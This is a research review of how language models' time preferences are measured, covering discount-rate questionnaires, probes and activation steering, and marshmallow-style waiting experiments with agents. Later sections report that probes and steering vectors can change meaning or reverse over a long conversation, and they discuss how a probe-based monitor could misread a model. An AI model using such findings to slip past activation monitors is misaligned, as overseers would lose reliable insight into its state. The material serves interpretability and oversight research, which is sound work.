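| GPT-4, choices in dollars | δ = 1.188 a year | $68 |
| People without addiction in the heroin study | k = 0.013 a day | $30 |
| Qwen3-4B, search (median) | k = 0.018 a day | $24 |

GPT-4 and Qwen3-4B are only about a dollar apart, yet one is described as impatient and the other as patient, mainly because the two studies compare them with different people. Every model in the table is impatient compared with the Danish participants, but all except Qwen3-4B in the search are patient compared with the people in the heroin study. The questionnaire uses small sums and offers the sooner payment immediately, and both features tend to make people look less patient. Goli and Singh placed even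 the sooner payment a month away to avoid the added appeal of immediate money.

The test used also matters, since the two values for Qwen3-4B are further apart than those for many pairs of different models. The amounts and the scenario matter too. With a k of 0.0025, $20,000 in 6 months is worth about $13,700 now and $100,000 in 10 years is worth about $9,900, so Qwen3-4B should take the $20,000. But in the investment test without a deadline, it chose the $100,000 in 97% of cases, so a k measured on sums under $100 evidently can't predict its choices about investments. Perhaps it discounts large sums less steeply, as people do. The prompt, which asked it to plan for a household's future, may also have influenced its choices.

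Finally, the studies tested models of different sizes and generations. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues asked 12 models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier 16 classic psychology questions, and compared their answers with people's. On the six questions about preferences, the larger and newer models tended to give more human-like answers. Claude 2 matched the typical human answer on one of the six, and Claude 3 Opus on four. On questions about beliefs, such as estimates of probability, the larger and newer models tended to give more rational answers. A 2023 finding about GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to how a later model will behave, and the direction of change between generations may depend on the kind of question.

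### What an isolated question leaves out

Better single-turn tests could settle many of these disagreements, but they would not show whether or how a preference changes over a conversation. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think time preference matters most in multi-turn and agentic settings, though their own experiments are all single-turn. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* also calls for research on multi-turn interactions.

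In the example of the coding agent that can patch or rebuild the billing software, a researcher can put a single remark, such as a complaint about the budget or praise for a careful repair last week, into a short prompt and measure its effect. But a real conversation contains many such remarks, some favouring the patch and some the rebuild, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Researchers can only find out how the model responds to the whole mixture by testing the remarks together.

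The model's own earlier statements can affect its later choices too. If an agent announced at step 3 that it would rebuild the software, the announcement might make it more likely to continue when the work gets difficult, or it might have no effect. Single-turn tests remove this influence on purpose. Goli and Singh deleted the conversation after every question so that one answer could not affect the next.

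Goli and Singh's method also suggests that a model's own earlier words can affect its later answers. GPT sometimes replied to the instructions by saying that, as an AI, it had no preferences. To make refusals less likely in the questions that followed, Goli and Singh replaced its reply with a sentence in which it agreed to take part and choose one of the options. If an invented reply can affect whether a model answers, a commitment the model actually made earlier might well affect which option it picks.

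Progress in a task is harder to imitate, because the situations an agent reaches depend on its earlier choices. A researcher could write a prompt that describes the rebuild at step 70, with ten minutes of work left, and ask the agent whether it would continue. But an agent that gives up at step 5 never gets to step 70, and one that works slowly may get there with an hour of work left. The answer to the prompt shows what the agent would do in that situation, but not how often it would get there.

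In all these tests of time preference, the model also never learns the result of its choice. An agent sees results as it works. Suppose it starts three test runs that should each take ten minutes, and each takes forty. It now has good evidence that delays will be longer than the instructions suggested, and it may settle for the patch even though its discount rate hasn't changed. An isolated question can describe such delays, but an agent may respond differently to a description than to a series of delays in its own task.

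Feeding results back to a model is practical. In one experiment on models' beliefs rather than their patience, Bini and colleagues asked models to forecast a series of numbers, revealed the next number, and sent the whole conversation back with a request for a new forecast.

### Does sensitivity to prompts predict a shift across turns?

One could argue that tests with long conversations are unnecessary. A model has only its context to go on, so a conversation is in effect a long prompt, and single-turn tests have already shown that prompts change the time preferences a model expresses. If a model's choices change with the language of the prompt, an assigned role or the order of two options, they should also change over forty messages.

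The models in these studies changed their answers so easily that it would be surprising if no conversation could change them. But a company that uses a coding agent also needs to know whether the agent will become more or less patient, by how much, and whether the change will last.

Single-turn results can show that a model is sensitive to a prompt, but they give little help in predicting which way its time preferences will shift. Telling models to be future-oriented made DeepSeek-reasoner more patient and GPT-4o less so. Written reasoning led GPT-4 to wait more often and Qwen3-4B to wait less often. The direction can also depend on the test, even with the same model and prompt. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a person with a heroin addiction, its discount rate k rose from 0.0016 to 0.0025 on the questionnaire, while its median k fell from 0.057 to 0.002 in the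 search. The search figures rest on only eight or nine items each.

The size of an effect in one prompt is also a poor guide to how much a model's preferences will shift over a conversation. An instruction to be "present-oriented" names what the researcher is measuring, whereas a user's passing remark about a tight month is a much weaker cue among everything else in the context. Option order has a huge effect on some models, but if users mention the sooner option first about as often as the later one, the effect will make individual answers erratic without making the model more or less patient on average. A long conversation could even make the model's choices more consistent, for example if the user explained early on what the money is for.

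Single-turn tests can't show how long a remark keeps affecting the model's answers, because the remark always comes in the same short prompt as the question. Suppose a user says in the third message that the rent is due tomorrow, and in the tenth that a friend has paid it. At the fortieth message, the user asks whether to take $50 now or $80 in 30 days. The model might take the correction into account, or it might still favour the immediate cash because of a worry the user no longer has. A prompt that contains only the first remark about the rent can't distinguish these outcomes, because it leaves out the correction and the thirty messages that followed.

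## Do internal representations of time preference change over a conversation?

An early remark about rent can affect a model's answer at the fortieth message only through the activations the model computes from the conversation. If researchers could read time preference from those activations, they could track it from turn to turn and might notice a shift before it appeared in any choice. Experiments with single prompts have found signals that look suitable for this. But experiments with longer conversations, which concerned facts and ethics rather than time, suggest that the same signal can mean different things at different turns.

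### Where time preference appears in a single prompt

Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained a linear probe at each of the 36 layers (numbered 0 to 35) of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They used pairs of answers to the same question, one short-term, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting", and one long-term, such as "Culture-building and capability development". Neither answer mentioned time explicitly. On held-out pairs, accuracy was about 80% at layer 0, passed 95% at around layer 17 and peaked at 99.2% at layer 26, where the probe got one of the 120 test answers wrong. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%.

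Because the researchers supplied both answers, the probe detects which kind of answer the text contains, not which one the model would choose. Its 80% accuracy at layer 0, where the model has done little more than look up the words, suggests that vocabulary alone is often enough to distinguish the two kinds of answer.

To find out which parts of the model influence its choices, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measured how far the second run's choice moved:

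recovery = (y_patched − y_original) / (y_source − y_original)

Here y is the difference between the model's scores for the two options. A recovery of 0 means copying had no effect, and a recovery of 1 means the second run now favours the same option as the first, just as strongly. In one pair, the prompts differed only in the 8-month deadline, which switched the model from the 10-year investment to the 6-month one. Copying the residual stream from the prompt with the deadline gave a recovery of about 0.1 at layer 20 and about 1.0 at layer 24, so the deadline seems to take effect between those layers.

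Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) component, which processes the information at a single token. Across 71 pairs of prompts, the attention components of layers 21 and 24 and the MLP components of layers 31 and 35 had the largest effects. Rios-Sialer and colleagues combined these results with those from the probes and from a faster approximation of patching, and concluded that time preference is located in layers 17 to 35.

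Those layers make up more than half of the model and have other functions too. At layers 19 to 31, for example, a probe could detect with about 95% accuracy how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far. Some of the components may also process deadlines rather than preferences. The MLP components had strong effects in the 57 pairs where both prompts stated a deadline, but much weaker effects in the 10 pairs where neither did. In a conversation where nobody mentions a deadline, the attention components of layers 21 and 22 are probably a better place to look.

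### How a deadline becomes a choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also examined how the activations change just before the model replies. They used 4,588 investment prompts with deadlines from one second to five centuries, or with no deadline. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most.

The chat program inserts four tokens between a user's message and the reply: a marker that ends the user's message, a line break, a marker that opens the next message, and the word "assistant". At the first of these tokens, the activations lie roughly in order of deadline, from seconds to centuries, but prompts that will lead to a short-term choice still overlap with those that will lead to a long-term one. Over the next two tokens, the attention components rearrange this pattern. By the word "assistant", the activations form two separate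 groups, one for each choice. Activations for prompts without a deadline start away from the others and join the pattern over the same tokens.

So the model's choice is visible in its activations before it starts its reply. The model may not have reached that choice by weighing the deadline, because in the investment test it mostly picked whichever option came first once a deadline appeared. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also call their plots descriptive and did not formally test how well the groups separate.

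Every turn of a conversation has one of these handovers, so researchers could measure the model's internal representation of time preference at forty points in a forty-turn conversation, each just before the model commits to a response. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured it only at the first handover.

The researchers found signs that the model's encoding of deadlines changes even within one prompt. Short deadlines lay on the negative side of the first principal component at the end of the section that told the model to select an option, but on the positive side at the end of the next section, which specified the reply format. Part of this reversal could be an artefact, since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and they fitted the components separately at each position. Still, it is a reason to check a probe at every position where it will be used.

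### Changing choices from the inside

Steering can test whether the signal that a probe reads has any influence on the model's choices.

In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, steering worked best at layer 22 with a strength α of 50. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured its effect on 20 questions by comparing how probable the model found a long-term and a short-term answer:

S = average of [mean log-probability per token of the long-term answer − mean log-probability per token of the short-term answer]

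S rose from 0.17 to 1.39, a difference of 1.22. Since exp(1.22) is about 3.4, the researchers report that the relative odds of the long-term answer rose by a factor of about 3.4. This is a change per token of text. It does not mean that the model chose the long-term option 3.4 times as often, because the researchers did not count choices in this test. The quality of the model's writing began to suffer at a strength of 60, so the best setting was already close to the limit.

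Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did count choices, and they used a larger model, the 64-layer Qwen3-32B. (Shenk also worked on the study of the 4B model, so the two studies are not fully independent.) They found their steering direction by a similar subtraction of average activations. They then tested it on a type of question they had not used to find it, in which a user asks whether to take one sum now or another later. The later sum was 1 to 100 times the immediate one, and the delay ranged from an hour to ten years.

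They used the answers to estimate how many times larger the later payment had to be for the model to be indifferent between it and the immediate one. The table shows this ratio averaged over all delays, for steering at layer 40 and an immediate payment equivalent to $50.

| Steering | Multiple needed | Equivalent of $50 now | Chose the later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards short-term | 8.34 | $417 | 36.3% |
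| None | 2.67 | $134 | 54.7% |
| Towards long-term | 1.12 | $56 | 80.4% |

The true figure for short-term steering is probably higher than 8.34. At a delay of ten years, the model always took the immediate payment, even when the later one was 100 times as large, so the researchers could only record the multiple as 100.

These large effects came from adding a vector more than a third as long as the model's normal activations. Any disturbance of that size might change a model's answers, so Mráz and Shenk also steered with random vectors of the same length. The particular direction clearly matters. With the real direction, the required multiple was 4.55 to 14.46 times as high under short-term steering as under long-term steering, depending on the layer. With random vectors, this ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69, and the model did not become consistently more or less patient.

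It is harder to say what the direction represents. One of Mráz and Shenk's test questions begins "When the system fails, the first priority becomes". The short-term answer is about containing the damage, and the long-term one is about redesigning the architecture to prevent a recurrence. This is almost the same choice as patching or rebuilding the billing software, but the short-term answer is also more urgent and concrete, and the long-term one more strategic and abstract. Mráz and Shenk warn that their direction may capture this broader difference in style. Their probe results are a reason to take the warning seriously. The steering direction, used as a probe, separated 96% of answers with explicit time words but only 77% of those without them. Steering the model moderately towards the long term also improved its trip itineraries, while steering it towards the short term made them worse.

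A model's time preference may also shift because its attitude to risk does. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found a direction in several models' activations that tracked how cautious or risk-seeking their choices between lotteries were. Pushing the models towards risk-seeking lowered their implied discount rates, and pushing them towards caution raised them. A conversation about a dangerous investment could therefore make a model more cautious, and so less patient, without directly affecting any representation specific to time.

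Neither Rios-Sialer and colleagues nor Mráz and Shenk tested whether their probes and steering directions still work after a long conversation.

### What happened to factuality over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on this question. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, they studied whether a probe for true and false answers keeps working as a conversation develops. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters.

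The researchers wrote two kinds of yes/no questions. Generic questions had answers that no conversation should affect, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", which asks about conscious experience. They balanced the questions so that "yes" was correct about as often as "no", because otherwise a probe could have scored well just by detecting the word "yes".

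They then gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. As in the time-preference probes, the model did not choose the answer. They trained a probe on 90% of the generic questions to separate correct from incorrect answers and kept the rest for testing.

To follow the probe through a conversation, they calculated a margin score:

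margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

For each question qᵢ, φ is the probe's score for an answer, with higher scores meaning "more factual". The correct answer is aᵢ⁺ and the incorrect one is aᵢ⁻. If the correct answer to one question scores 4 and the incorrect answer scores −3, that question adds 7 to the margin. If the scores later change to −2 and 1, it adds −3, because the probe now scores the incorrect answer as more factual. If a conversation instead lowers both original scores by 5, the question still adds 7. The margin therefore changes only when the difference between the two answers' scores changes.

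In their first test, Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe with no earlier conversation in the context, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer to every question. After this instruction and two examples, the margin became negative, meaning the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed.

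The probe had probably learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. The model hadn't lost any facts. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by whether they were true. The new probe therefore had to rely on something that stayed the same when the prompt reversed the model's answers. The researchers used it in the rest of their main experiments.

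The main test used two conversations. In the first, published by Shanahan and Singler in 2024, a user and a chatbot discuss the chatbot's consciousness. The researchers had another model write the second, in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers presented each conversation to Gemma as if it had taken part, and tested the probe after each turn.

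In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. The model's answers changed too:

| Questions about | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
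| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The figures show the share of correct answers. The correct answers to some of the questions about consciousness are debatable, but Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation partly because its questions had less ambiguous answers. In that conversation, the model went from mostly right to always wrong, although it still answered 95% of general questions correctly. The model's accuracy on questions about its own identity fell to 63.3%, which suggests that the effect can spread to related topics.

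The generic questions are a control for whether the probe had stopped working in long contexts. In the same conversation where the margin became negative, the probe still separated true from false answers about sound and space, so the change was specific to the topic. The researchers had chosen which layer to use partly by checking that the probe handled generic questions there.

### Is the model playing a role?

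The effect might have depended on Gemma reading words it would never have written. To test this, the researchers had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, repeating the user's messages with small changes to fit those replies. The margin shifted in a similar way.

They also tested whether the subject matter alone was responsible. In one conversation, the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun at a user's request, and the probe's readings barely changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversation in which the model itself spoke as if it were conscious.

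In another test, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the readings moved back and forth depending on which side the model was taking, even though the facts under discussion stayed the same and every earlier argument was still in the context.

Lampinen and colleagues think role-play best explains these results. In their view, a conversation gives the model a part to play, such as a conscious machine or a spiritual guide, and the activations come to represent which answers fit that part. This would explain why the readings changed so quickly when the model switched sides, and why a story that was clearly fiction had little effect. They cite *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that a persona given by a prompt can appear in a model's activations.

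According to Lampinen and colleagues, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) offers a different account, interpreting similar changes as updates to a model's beliefs about which underlying concepts are relevant in the context. Each new sentence counts as evidence for some concepts and against others. The two accounts can be reconciled fairly easily, because a model could infer from a conversation which role it has been given. But it would be strange for the updates to reverse with every change of speaker if they concerned only whether the model is conscious.

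In another experiment, the researchers added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the user asked the model to review its own replies and the model criticised them. The margin for chakra questions moved a long way back towards the correct answers, but it did not become positive. Time preference might behave the same way. If a user asks a model to answer as a gambler who needs cash tonight, and after thirty messages tells it to stop, its answers about money might return only part of the way to where they started.

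The role-play account is still tentative. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few concepts in a small number of conversations, some of them deliberately extreme, and didn't identify the mechanism behind the changes. Their main probe measured activations after an answer was in the context, so they could not easily check whether those activations had caused the model's answers. They also note that asking a question may change the role the model is playing. For example, a user who asks a plain factual question after a long discussion of chakras may prompt the model to play a different character.

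### Steering can reverse its effect

The changes also affected steering. For this experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations just before the model's answer that predicted whether the answer would be "yes". With no earlier conversation, pushing the activations in this direction made the model more likely to say yes to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say no.

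In the consciousness conversation, the push had a similar effect at the beginning and at the end. A steering vector's success in one long conversation is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another. Mráz and Shenk's direction made Qwen3-32B more patient in a single prompt, but anyone who wanted to use it at the fortieth turn would have to test it there.

Other methods of reading activations have similar problems. Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives consistent answers to yes/no questions without being told which answers are true. They kept only the runs that worked well on generic questions with no conversation, but after a conversation, many of these runs did worse than chance even on the generic questions. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which they cite in support of their conclusions, argues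 more broadly that interpretability methods need to account for how representations change over a context. For instance, researchers who use sparse autoencoders, a popular method that breaks activations down into a large set of features, usually assume that each feature means the same thing throughout the text.

But activations can change without causing a problem for a probe. *Meandering on Manifolds*, a post by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, describes how the activations of Llama 3.1 8B change as it reads short stories. The activations at the end of each sentence traced a path through a space of emotions as the mood of the story changed. If a story turns from happy to sad, a good probe for sadness should give a different reading. In the chakra conversation, by contrast, the correct answers stayed the same while the probe began to sort them the wrong way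 round, which suggests that the model's way of representing them had changed.

### How much of this applies to time preference?

It would be reasonable to expect something similar for time preference, but there are important differences, the first of which is what the probes detect. In a question about $50 now or $80 in 30 days, the $50 is the sooner payment regardless of what was said earlier in the conversation. A researcher could calculate a margin for a time probe by comparing its scores for the later and the sooner answer. A positive margin would show that the probe could still tell the two apart, but not which one the model preferred. To detect a preference, the researcher would need a probe that predicts the model's choice from activations before the answer, for example at the word "assistant".

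Factuality may also be unusually easy to reverse. An instruction to give false answers, or a role that involves believing false things, reverses which answer the model should give. Few conversations would reverse choices about time in this way. A user's tight budget is a reason to favor earlier payments, but $500 next week should still be a better choice than $50 today. A gradual shift in the readings therefore seems more likely than a complete reversal.

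The results for generic questions suggest that the topic of a conversation matters a great deal. If time preference follows the same pattern, forty messages about an unrelated spreadsheet should have little effect on how a model represents a choice between $50 sooner and $80 later, but forty messages about debt collectors might have a large effect. This is only a prediction, but it is easy to test.

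Model size is another reason for caution. Lampinen and colleagues found somewhat weaker changes in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 than in the 27-billion one, and little reliable change in the 4-billion version. Rios-Sialer and colleagues worked mostly on a 4-billion-parameter model. Even if its activations stayed stable over a long conversation, those of a larger model might still change.

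The result for the small Gemma also doesn't show that the small Qwen would be stable. The two models come from different companies, and Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether size itself was responsible or the smaller Gemma was just worse at using a long context.

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the opposite-day test, and the probe's readings also reversed with Qwen3 14B. They could not use this model for the longer conversations because, even without any conversation, it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, about what guessing would produce. Research on time preference would not have this problem, because choices between payments usually have no correct answer, but it would need a model whose choices are stable at the start. Qwen3-32B is an obvious candidate. It is larger than any model Lampinen and colleagues tested, and Mráz and Shenk have already found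 a direction that influences its choices about money.

### Why a changed reading is ambiguous

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on single prompts to predict whether a model will choose a later payment. At the first turn of a conversation, the probe's reading is 2, which means the model leans towards the later payment. At the fortieth, it is −1. The drop may mean the model has become less patient, but two other explanations would also fit the readings.

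A simplified model of the activations makes this clear. Suppose that the activations h consist of two parts:

h = p·u + z

Here p is the model's preference, which is positive if it leans towards the later payment. The direction u is the code in which the model represents this preference, and z is everything else in the activations, such as the topic and tone of the conversation. If w stands for the probe's fixed coefficients, its reading is

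w·h = p(w·u) + w·z

The reading can change because p, u or z has changed:

| | Preference p | Match between probe and code (w·u) | Effect of everything else (w·z) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The preference changes | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The code changes | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Everything else changes | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The model has become less patient only in the second row. In the third, it has the same preference but represents it in a different direction, so the probe measures it incorrectly. In the last, the preference and its representation are both unchanged, but the conversation has changed some other part of the activations that the probe also picks up. Training the probe on single prompts doesn't prevent this, because those prompts never contained the kinds of variation that forty turns can produce, and no one has checked the probe under those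 conditions.

The experiments on factuality contain probable examples of each case. When the margin for chakra questions became negative, the model's answers to them became wrong, so something that mattered for its behaviour had changed. A change of code more easily explains why the steering vector's effect reversed. After the consciousness conversation, the probe rated both correct and incorrect answers as somewhat less factual, as a change in everything else would cause it to do. After the model criticised its own replies about chakras, the margin for general facts fell unexpectedly, but the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so a monitor that relied on the probe would have reported a problem that hardly appeared in the answers.

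The reading can also stay the same when the preference changes. If p fell from 2 to −1 while w·z rose from 0 to 3, the reading would still be 2, and the researcher would miss the change.

The most direct way to separate these explanations is to compare the probe's reading with the model's choices at the same point in the conversation. If the reading falls and the model also starts to require a larger payment for waiting, its choices have at least changed, whatever the cause. If the reading falls but the choices stay the same, the probe is probably wrong. A researcher can also supply both sooner and later answers and check whether the probe still separates them, or train a new probe on activations from that turn. If the new probe works well where the old one fails, the way the model represents time preference has probably changed.

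This makes a probe less useful as a substitute for asking the model questions, but it matters most for people who want to use probes as a safeguard. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's activations during use and intervening if they drift from the expected pattern. Suppose a company did this with the agent that repairs its billing software. After forty messages about a serious outage, the context would be full of urgent language, and the probe's reading might fall even though the agent's preferences hadn't changed. The monitor would then steer the agent towards the long term, and the agent might begin a two-hour rebuild when the invoices needed to go out at once. If the effect of steering had also reversed, as it did after the chakra conversation, steering meant to make the agent more patient would make it less patient.

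## Do models keep waiting when they must choose again at every step?

An agent rebuilding the billing software has to keep choosing the rebuild, because at any step it could stop and settle for the patch. A question about $50 now or $80 in 30 days doesn't test this, since the chooser answers once and can't give up during the 30 days. Two studies from Carleton University, both adapted from the marshmallow experiment, let models give up at any step.

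### The marshmallow experiment

Mischel and his colleagues began their experiments at Stanford's Bing Nursery School in the late 1960s, according to *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification*. In the best-known version, children could have one marshmallow right away or two if they waited for the experimenter to come back. *Rational snacking* (Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin, 2013) reports that when the treat stayed in view, most children gave up before the full 15 or 20 minutes, after an average of about 6 minutes. Children who waited longer later scored higher on college admission tests, and psychologists came to treat the experiment as a measure of self-control, but the link with test scores now looks weaker. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Barragan-Jason, Atance and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger study by Watts and others in which it disappeared after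 the researchers accounted for the children's background and early environment.

Giving up can also be sensible. Kidd and colleagues first had 28 children wait for better art supplies and stickers. The experimenter returned with the promised items for half of them, and apologised to the other half for having none. In the marshmallow test that followed, the first group waited 12 minutes on average and the second group 3. Nine of the 14 children in the first group waited the full 15 minutes, compared with one of 14 in the second.

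Giving up also makes sense if a long wait so far suggests a longer one to come. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* reports that people expect this in several situations, as one might when a bus is very late.

### Twenty chances to stop

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran a version of this experiment 84,540 times with agents based on eight models. The prompt told each agent that it had one marshmallow, could eat it at any time, and would receive two if it waited 20 minutes. Each step counted as one simulated minute, and the program announced how many had passed. At each step, the agent wrote down a thought and then answered either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating, which the researchers call claiming the reward, ended the run with a score of 1 point, while waiting to the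 end scored 2.

The researchers varied four things:

- whether the agent was alone or could see what other agents had chosen
- whether it had to question itself before answering, or only could (it had up to three questions per step)
- its age: a child, an adult, a senior or unspecified
- its feelings about the treat: craving it, liking it, neutral or unspecified

This gives 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64 conditions for each model.

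The smaller study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), used the same 64 conditions for 19,200 runs with a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The two datasets probably overlap. Gemini is also one of the eight models in the larger study, both studies report exactly 15 invalid runs, and their counts of Gemini's claims are close (4,619 in one, and 4,545 with a classified reason in the other). The smaller study therefore provides only weak independent confirmation of the larger one.

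### Survival curves and hazard

Both studies use survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live after a treatment. In psychology, Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017) used it in *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* to estimate how likely people were to quit while waiting for money.

A survival curve shows the share of agents still waiting after each step. The hazard is the chance that an agent claims at a given step, given that it has waited until then. Suppose that 62 of 1,000 agents claim at the first step and 7 more at the second. The hazard is 62/1,000, or 6.2%, at the first step and 7/938, or about 0.7%, at the second. After two steps, 931 agents are still waiting, so the survival curve stands at 93.1%. In general, survival after step t is the product of the chances of getting through each step so far:

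S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ)

To estimate the effect of each condition, the researchers fitted this model:

log[hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t))] = αₜ + Xᵢ·β

Here hᵢ(t) is agent i's hazard at step t. Each step has its own baseline αₜ, so the hazard can rise or fall over the run. Xᵢ lists the conditions that apply to the agent, and β contains the effect of each one. The left side is the log odds of claiming, so a condition with coefficient β multiplies the odds by exp(β), its odds ratio. For the child persona in the larger study, β was 2.157, which gives an odds ratio of about 8.65.

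An odds ratio applies at every step, so its effect accumulates. If adult agents had a 1% hazard at each step, about 82% of them would last 20 steps. Multiplying the odds by 8.65 would raise the hazard to 8.0%, and only 19% would last. An odds ratio of 1.10 would lower the share that lasts from 82% to about 80%.

The statistical model assumes that a condition multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step. This is doubtful for the personas, because Bogdanov and colleagues found that the child and craving personas mainly increased claims in the first few minutes. The 8.65 is better read as an average over the run.

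### Which agents claimed

In the larger study, 82.4% of agents waited to the end, 6.2% claimed at the first step, and the other 11.4% claimed in between. Gemini was less patient in the smaller study, where 75.9% waited to the end and 12.5% claimed at the first step.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe three patterns of hazard. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, the hazard stayed low and nearly flat. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1, it spiked early and then dropped. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it peaked twice, at the start and in minutes 14 to 19. The boundaries between these patterns are loose, since the paper groups Qwen3-235B with the near-flat models in one place and with the early-spike models in another.

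The table gives the odds ratios from both studies. A number above 1 means more claiming than in the condition used for comparison.

| Condition | Eight models | Gemini only |
|---|---|---|
| Child, compared with adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior, compared with adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Liking the treat, compared with craving it | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Neutral about the treat, compared with craving it | 0.26 | 0.03 |
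| Compulsory self-questioning, compared with optional | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Alone, compared with seeing peers | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The personas had by far the largest effects. In both studies, almost every agent waited to the end when the researchers specified neither an age nor feelings about the treat. The 82.4% figure therefore depends heavily on how many agents the researchers asked to play a child or to crave sweets.

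Requiring Gemini agents to question themselves slightly reduced the share that waited to the end without claiming, from 77.6% to 74.1%. Manakina and colleagues had expected the questions to help agents hold out, and suggest that they may instead draw attention to the temptation. Written reasoning had mixed effects in single-turn tests, making GPT-4 more patient and Qwen3-4B less patient.

The studies disagree about whether seeing peers makes agents less likely to wait. Manakina and colleagues conclude that seeing other agents increases temptation, because Gemini's odds of claiming were 0.78 times as high when it was alone. In the larger study, the ratio was 0.99, which is indistinguishable from no effect. But even for Gemini, the share of agents who waited to the end barely differed, at 76.3% alone and 75.4% with visible peers. If the Gemini runs are the same in both studies, the other seven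 models must on balance have claimed slightly more often when alone, so the 0.99 may be an average of opposite effects. A peer that eats its marshmallow changes neither the reward nor the remaining wait, so an effect of peers would more likely be imitation than a change in time preference.

### What a fixed preference predicts

Suppose an agent's time preference stays the same throughout the run. At step t, counting from 0, it can have one marshmallow now or two after the remaining 20 − t minutes. If w(D) is the weight it gives to a reward D minutes away, it should wait as long as

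2·w(20 − t) > 1

The remaining delay shrinks with every step, so w increases and the left side can only grow. An agent that has reason to wait at the start therefore has an even better reason at every later step. If it has no reason to wait at the start, it should claim immediately, because one marshmallow later is worth less to it than one now. An agent with a fixed preference therefore either claims at the first step or never claims.

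This holds for any weight that falls with delay, including the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic chooser planned to wait for $80 but then took $50 because the $50 was 60 days away at first and became tempting as it approached. The single marshmallow, by contrast, is available from the start, and only the larger reward gets closer. The table shows how the value of two marshmallows grows for two hyperbolic choosers, with k measured per minute.

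| Minutes left | Value of two marshmallows, k = 0.04 | Value of two marshmallows, k = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.89 |

The chooser with a k of 0.04 waits until the end. The one with a k of 0.06 takes its marshmallow immediately, but it would wait the rest of the time if it couldn't take the marshmallow during the first five minutes.

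Adding a constant risk or cost doesn't change the prediction. An agent might think there is a 1% chance every minute that the promise will be broken, or might find every minute equally tedious, but the remaining risk and tedium also shrink as it waits. Uncertainty about the delay, which works well as an explanation for children, doesn't fit either, because the prompt gave the full length of the wait and the program reported how many minutes had passed.

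The dividing line between the two choosers is a k of 0.05 a minute, or 72 a day, which is extremely impatient. The highest k that Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded for Qwen3-4B on any item was 0.657 a day, less than a hundredth as much. Money and marshmallows may not be comparable, but a model with discount rates near those found in single-turn tests should wait every time. The experiment is therefore a poor way to measure ordinary differences in patience, because a model's k could rise tenfold during the run without the model making a single claim.

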